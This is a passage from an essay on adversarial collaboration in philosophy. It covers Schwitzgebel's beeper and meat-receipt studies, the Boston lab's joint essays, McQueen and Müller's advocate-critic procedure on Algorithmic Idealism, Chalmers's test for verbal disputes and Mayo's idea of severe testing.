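The 29 signatories agreed on a claim, but they did not try to test their dispute under rules fixed in advance. A few philosophers have run such tests. In the earliest projects, the opponents could collect data on part of their question. In 2026, two groups published attempts to do it without data.

### A beeper and a stack of receipts

Eric Schwitzgebel, who tested with Cushman whether the order of scenarios sways philosophers' judgments, has collaborated with opponents several times. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, he calls the experience mostly positive. From 2004 to 2011 he worked with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt on whether people can accurately describe their own experience. Hurlburt thinks they can if an interviewer uses a good enough method, while Schwitzgebel thinks people get even their current experience wrong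 far more often than they suppose.

Russell Hurlburt and Eric Schwitzgebel recruited a volunteer, whom they call Melanie, and gave her a beeper that went off at random moments. At each beep she noted what had been in her mind just before it. Both men interviewed her about these moments and then argued over how much of her account to believe. Their book, *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), contains the interviews and the arguments.

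This broke a general dispute about introspection into many small ones about particular reports, and the two could sometimes agree on those. But they could not check any report against Melanie's experience itself. They had only her words, what she said on other days and what psychologists know about people in general, and they weighed this evidence differently. Years later Schwitzgebel still described Hurlburt as the advocate and himself as the sceptic.

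His other long project, begun in 2017, had a cleaner test. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer wanted to know whether teaching university students about the ethics of eating meat changes what they buy. Cokelet and Singer expected it would. Schwitzgebel was doubtful, with some reason, since he and Joshua Rust had found that ethics professors behave much like other professors.

The three assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to one of two topics. One group read an article about the ethics of eating meat, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the subject with a teaching assistant. The other group did the same with charitable giving. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, covering purchases before and after the lesson. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52%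 to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other.

Schwitzgebel had lost, and the result was hard for him to explain away because the study used receipts. On a questionnaire, students could have pleased their teachers just by ticking the right box. The study did not show which part of the lesson made the difference, and it covered only students whose purchases the researchers could trace.

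Both projects concerned questions that philosophers care about, but the opponents tested empirical claims. The receipts show how a lesson affects students, and a philosopher who sees nothing wrong with eating meat can accept that evidence. If Schwitzgebel and Singer had disagreed about whether eating meat is wrong, they would have had no comparable data to collect.

### Two projects that collapsed

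Schwitzgebel has also had two collaborations fail early, and he blames a lack of common ground for both. In one, he believed that he and his opponent had agreed to set aside an unpublished study because it was a poor test of their question. While they were trying alternatives, the opponent secretly kept collecting data for the old study, got a statistically significant result, published it and saw no need for more evidence. In the other, it slowly became clear that the approach one collaborator preferred would never satisfy the other two.

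His advice follows from these failures. Opponents should agree early on their methods, including a test that they can run and that would interest them whatever the result. They should all sign a single account of the methods and findings, but each side may interpret them differently at the end. Schwitzgebel expects opponents to keep disagreeing about what a result means, and thinks that a project can collapse at the last stage if they insist on complete agreement.

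His remaining advice is to choose a partner who argues openly, which applies even where there is nothing to measure. An open partner gives her actual reasons for her view, so her opponent knows what would change her mind. A "lawyerly" partner offers whatever reasons sound persuasive and replaces them as they fail. For example, a compatibilist may cite Frankfurt's story about the device in Anna's brain even though she was a compatibilist before she heard it and would remain one if somebody refuted it. An opponent could spend a year on that story without addressing her actual reasons.

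In a commentary on Schwitzgebel's advice, the philosopher Justin Sytsma's only complaint is that it does not go far enough. He thinks all philosophers, except those doing formal work, should ask what evidence would test their views, and that anyone who cannot think of any should consider what this implies about the view. He compares people to slices of Swiss cheese, with biases and blind spots as the holes. A stack of slices covers the holes only if they are in different places, so opponents are more useful than friends. Sytsma adds, though, that the further apart opponents are, the harder it will be for them to reach a conclusion they can all sign.

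His demand for evidence is too strong as a general rule. One-boxers and two-boxers can't name an experiment that would favour either side because they already agree on what would happen, not because either side is avoiding the facts. But the point about holes still applies, since a philosopher who overlooks an objection needs someone to raise it, whether or not it concerns anything measurable.

### The Boston proposal

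The Mind and Morality Lab at Boston University applies the method to ordinary philosophical argument. Victor Kumar founded it after visiting a psychology laboratory at Harvard, where people spent their weekly meetings improving one another's experiments. Philosophers, by contrast, mostly go to talks and attack them. *My Philosophy Lab*, Kumar's account of the group, describes ten to twelve regular members, including students, who meet online. One presents an idea and the rest try to strengthen it. As a rule of thumb, they raise only objections they are willing to help answer.

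Kumar came to worry that this made the group too agreeable, so the members decided to draw on their political differences to look for topics that divide them and write joint essays on them. He says they have already run a first experiment of this kind. The essays are about 2,000 words long and take a few weeks, whereas a journal article can take years.

Kumar and colleagues recommended adversarial collaboration to other philosophers in September 2026, and they began by discussing bias. Scientists often collect and analyse data in ways that unintentionally favour their own hypotheses, and working with an adversary is a known remedy. Philosophers have no data to skew, but they choose which examples to discuss, which objections to answer and which version of the rival view to attack. An opponent who has to co-author the paper will notice if all these choices favour one side.

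One of the group's rules is that collaborators agree beforehand to publish whatever comes of the debate. Anderson and colleagues raise a problem for this rule in a comic dialogue whose only topic is whether to write it. Derek Anderson wants to, but Kumar thinks it would be a waste of time, which Anderson says makes him the ideal adversary. Anderson then cites the rule as a reason to publish. Kumar asks whether anyone who opens such a debate must publish the result, however pointless, and Anderson concedes an exception for essays that come to nothing. Rachel McKinney objects that if scientists should publish null results, philosophers should publish failed arguments.

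McKinney's comparison is only partly right. An experiment that finds nothing is informative because the researchers fixed the test in advance and could have found an effect. Readers learn less from a failed argument, since somebody may later repair it. Still, if an argument's most eager defender has spent months on it with her best critic and failed to make it work, other philosophers would benefit from knowing.

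A better reason for the rule is that, without it, whoever is losing can withdraw and nobody will hear about the project. Anderson's exception brings back this danger, because someone has to decide whether an essay has fizzled out, and the losing side will be the first to think it has. Kahneman's protocol left such decisions to an arbiter, and philosophers who adopt the rule probably need one too.

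The dialogue also covers what happens if one side persuades the other halfway through. A psychologist who loses faith in her theory can still help run the agreed experiment, but a philosopher who has been persuaded has no more objections to contribute. Anderson asks McKinney not to make her arguments too strong, in case she convinces Kumar and ends the collaboration. McKinney replies that they should not write the essay, because they would argue too persuasively and lose their adversary.

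The lab's members are colleagues who like one another and meet regularly, which makes collaboration easier for them than for most opponents. But friends who have talked for years may also have the same blind spots. Tetlock warned that in psychology, adversarial collaboration works best for the opponents who need it least, and his warning applies here too.

### An idealist and a realist

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller have gone furthest in writing down a procedure for disputes that no experiment can readily settle. Their *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports finding no philosophy journal article that had applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical dispute. There are many books of debate, but in most of them the opponents contribute separate essays and replies, as Boghossian and Williamson did. Biologists adapting the method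 to ecology and evolution have had similar difficulties. An account of this work from Lund University stresses the special challenge of conceptual disputes that shape whole research traditions.

McQueen and Müller give one person the role of advocate for a theory and the other the role of critic. They then proceed as follows:

1. Together they identify the theory's weak points and try to agree on what evidence or argument would answer the critic's concerns, or show that the theory needs revision.
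2. The critic states the strongest version of the theory in his own words and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects him.
3. The critic develops objections, which the advocate checks for misunderstandings.
4. The advocate replies using only what defenders of the theory have already published. They repeat the last two steps as often as necessary.
5. They finish when the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas.

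If the advocate can easily answer every objection, the critic has not found a real problem, and the two publish nothing. This is nearly the opposite of the Boston rule. It spares readers some dull papers, but failed projects will go unreported, so nobody will know how often the method works.

They tried the procedure on Müller's own theory, Algorithmic Idealism, in *Realism about the external world* (2026). McQueen, a realist, believes that reality is fundamentally a physical world that observers live in. Müller thinks the fundamental things are "self states", patterns of information that each describe everything about a person at one moment, including what the person is not aware of. Self states are not located in any world. A law gives the chance of each possible next state. In the simplest version, the states are strings of 0s and 1s that grow one digit at a time, and the next digit is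 more likely to be the one that makes the string easier to compress. After 01010101, for example, a 0 is likelier than a 1. In Müller's view, the physical world is a regularity that emerges from these transitions.

Müller supports the theory with a puzzle from cosmology. If the universe lasts long enough, random fluctuations may produce brains complete with false memories, and these "Boltzmann brains" may vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Anyone who believes this seems forced to conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain. But then her memories of physics are probably false, and she has lost her reason for believing in Boltzmann brains. Müller replies that she is her self state, not one of the brains that carry it. The sensible question for her is what will happen to her next. An ordinary future continues her present state much more simply than sudden disintegration does, so it is far more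 probable, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

McQueen asked what Müller's probabilities are probabilities of, and objected to two possible answers. If they are chances that a self will jump from one state to another, some states may be left without a self. For example, a relative whose self had made an unlikely jump would still be talking at the dinner table, but with no self. If selves are instead only bundles of connected states, something has to connect the states, and states that are not in space or time lack the obvious connections.

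He also doubted the answer to the puzzle. Müller had written that the self state of an insect walking towards the edge of a table may contain information about the edge, even if the insect is unaware of it. By the same reasoning, a Boltzmann brain's state may contain information about the chaos around it, in which case its disintegration would be predictable and no longer improbable.

Müller answered that randomly formed brains have almost no correlation with their surroundings, so hardly any of them contain such information. As for the probabilities in his theory, he pointed out that physicists use quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. But he conceded that he cannot yet rely on this comparison. Physicists can repeat an experiment many times and let anyone count the results, whereas his theory predicts what one person will experience, which others often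 cannot check. He also accepted that he had not said enough in his publications about how people should predict their future when they know only part of their own state.

McQueen and Müller count this as a success, and in one way it clearly was. Müller had to admit two gaps in public, and readers can see exactly where they are. But he conceded only that his postulates need further clarification, not that they need changing, so the result only loosely satisfies the last step. The two men also judged their own success, and they leave it to the reader to decide whether there is an external world.

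They think the main discovery was a difference between physicists and philosophers. Müller wants a theory that yields predictions, and can accept some uncertainty about what its terms mean. McQueen wants to know what the theory says about the world. Their dispute about reality had partly become a dispute about what a theory is for, as we would expect from the third step in the case for pessimism. But they also kept working on the original objections.

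In a companion project they swapped roles. McQueen defended a proposal he had developed with Chalmers, on which consciousness makes wavefunctions collapse and integrated information theory supplies the measure of consciousness. Müller questioned whether anyone could still test it in practice. With a neutral mediator, Ian Durham, they worked through the smallest example they could construct. They found that for the rate of collapse to depend on how conscious states differ in quality, the equations need surprisingly many extra terms. Here the opponents did have something like an experiment, because neither could know the result of the calculation in advance.

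### Substitutes for an experiment

Stating an opponent's view to her satisfaction is the easiest of these practices to adopt. The parties do not have to agree on who is right, or even on what counts as evidence, because each is the authority on her own beliefs. But the practice will not settle much on its own. For example, by stating the one-boxers' position well, Lewis discovered why they could ignore his best reply.

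Saying in advance what would change one's mind is harder in philosophy than in science. A psychologist can fully describe an experiment and its possible results before running it. But describing an argument in enough detail to say whether it would be convincing almost amounts to giving the argument. A compatibilist who has read the literature has already heard the objections she can describe, and they haven't changed her mind.

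A philosopher can still commit in advance on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. She might say that she would give up her view if someone proved that it implied a certain absurdity, or if most people turned out not to share a judgment she relies on. Calculations, proofs and surveys can all surprise the people who ask for them, so a good joint project in philosophy might begin by looking for ones that nobody has done yet. Bell in effect did this when he asked what local hidden variables imply for filters at different angles.

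Opponents can also check whether they disagree about anything besides a word, using a test from Chalmers's 2011 article *Verbal Disputes*. They stop using the contested word and look for another sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find none, their dispute was probably verbal. Lewis did something similar when he replaced "rational" with two technical terms.

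Suppose that determinism is true, and that Anna signed her contract in order to cheat the other party. A compatibilist says that she signed freely and an incompatibilist denies it. They agree to stop using the word "free" and its relatives, and go through some other claims:

| Claim | Compatibilist | Incompatibilist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody forced or deceived Anna, and she did what she wanted to do. | Agrees | Agrees |
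| The distant past and the laws of nature together fixed that she would sign. | Agrees | Agrees |
| A court should punish her if this will deter other cheats. | Agrees | Agrees |
| She deserves to suffer for what she did, even if her suffering helps nobody. | Agrees | Disagrees |

If the two philosophers had also agreed on the last claim, and on everything else they could think of, they would only have been arguing about which of Anna's features to call freedom. But their disagreement is real, and they now know that they should be discussing what people deserve. A different compatibilist, who thinks that nobody ever deserves to suffer, might have no dispute with this incompatibilist. We therefore have to run the test on particular people, and we can learn little about one pair of philosophers from another pair's result.

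The two can also run out of words to substitute. If they suspect that they mean different things by "deserves", they can drop that word too and ask whether Anna's suffering would be good in itself. But Chalmers thinks some concepts, perhaps including the moral "ought", are so basic that no simpler vocabulary is available for restating a dispute about them.

### When the standard of testing is the subject

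Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, is known for the idea of severe testing. On her account, data support a claim only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws, had there been any. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, Mayo is pleased that *Teams of Rivals*, which was written by scientists, uses this idea to explain why adversarial collaborations deserve confidence. Each side has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely. Philosophers of statistics would find it harder to apply severe testing to their own disputes, even though they study what makes evidence good.

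In a standard example, two researchers each toss a coin 12 times and get nine heads and three tails. One had planned to toss it exactly 12 times, while the other had planned to stop at the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss. If the coin is fair, the chance of a result at least this favourable to heads is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. By the usual 5% threshold, only the second researcher has significant evidence that the coin favours heads.

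Mayo and others who judge a method by how often it would mislead people think that a researcher's plan for when to stop matters. Many Bayesians, who use data to update the probability of a hypothesis, disagree. They argue that the coin gave both researchers the same results, so both should draw the same conclusion, whatever their private intentions.

A joint experiment would not help, because both camps accept the two percentages, and a computer simulation of a million series of tosses would only confirm them. They disagree about whether such percentages matter to what we should believe once we have the data. They also could not use severity as a neutral standard, as two psychologists could, because a Bayesian who accepted it would already have conceded much of the dispute.

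But philosophers of statistics could collaborate on a narrower question. Both camps advise scientists, and they could predict which advice would lead a journal to publish fewer findings that fail to replicate. The result would not show what evidence is, and either camp could say that the journal had followed its advice badly. Still, both camps would have a reason to care how many of the journal's findings failed to replicate.

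### What such collaboration is for

Whether an adversarial collaboration is worth the trouble depends on what the collaborators want from it. In their dialogue, Anderson and his co-authors mention the aims of resolving otherwise intractable disagreements and earning the trust of outsiders. McQueen and Müller want new insight into a theory, and Sytsma wants to catch mistakes.

Resolution is the aim that normally requires a neutral test. The students' receipts served as one for Schwitzgebel and his opponents because all three had accepted them as a measure before seeing them. Some disputes can be resolved without such a test. A verbal dispute can end when the parties stop using a word, and a philosopher may give up a view because her opponent has derived a contradiction from it, which requires only shared logic. But most long philosophical disputes have survived because neither side's position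 contradicts itself.

Opponents can narrow a dispute without such a court. They only have to work out which claims they share, and each can say for herself what she accepts. In the example of Anna, a quarrel about freedom became a quarrel about desert. The new quarrel may be no easier to settle, but the two will waste less time on irrelevant arguments. Narrowing a dispute also brings some of the deeper understanding that Isch and colleagues list among the promises of adversarial collaboration in science.

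Reducing bias is probably the most realistic aim. An opponent can object to a caricature of her view or to a missing counterexample, even if she can't prove the view true. The two need to agree on what counts as a fair description and a valid inference, but most philosophers already do. The method is weakest against errors that both of them make. McQueen and Müller, for example, won't discover an assumption that neither thinks to question, however often they meet. This is a reason to prefer opponents from distant schools and perhaps to add a third person with no stake in the matter.

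Outsiders' trust is harder to assess, since nobody seems to have measured it for philosophy. People who cannot follow the arguments could reasonably give more weight to a claim that known opponents have both signed, as they might with the statement on the Repugnant Conclusion. They would need to believe that the procedure was fair, which is possible even if nobody knows how to settle the original question. They would also need to know that other members of each camp would have chosen these opponents to represent them, because a weak argument can seem to have survived a serious attack when its critic was never likely to object very hard.
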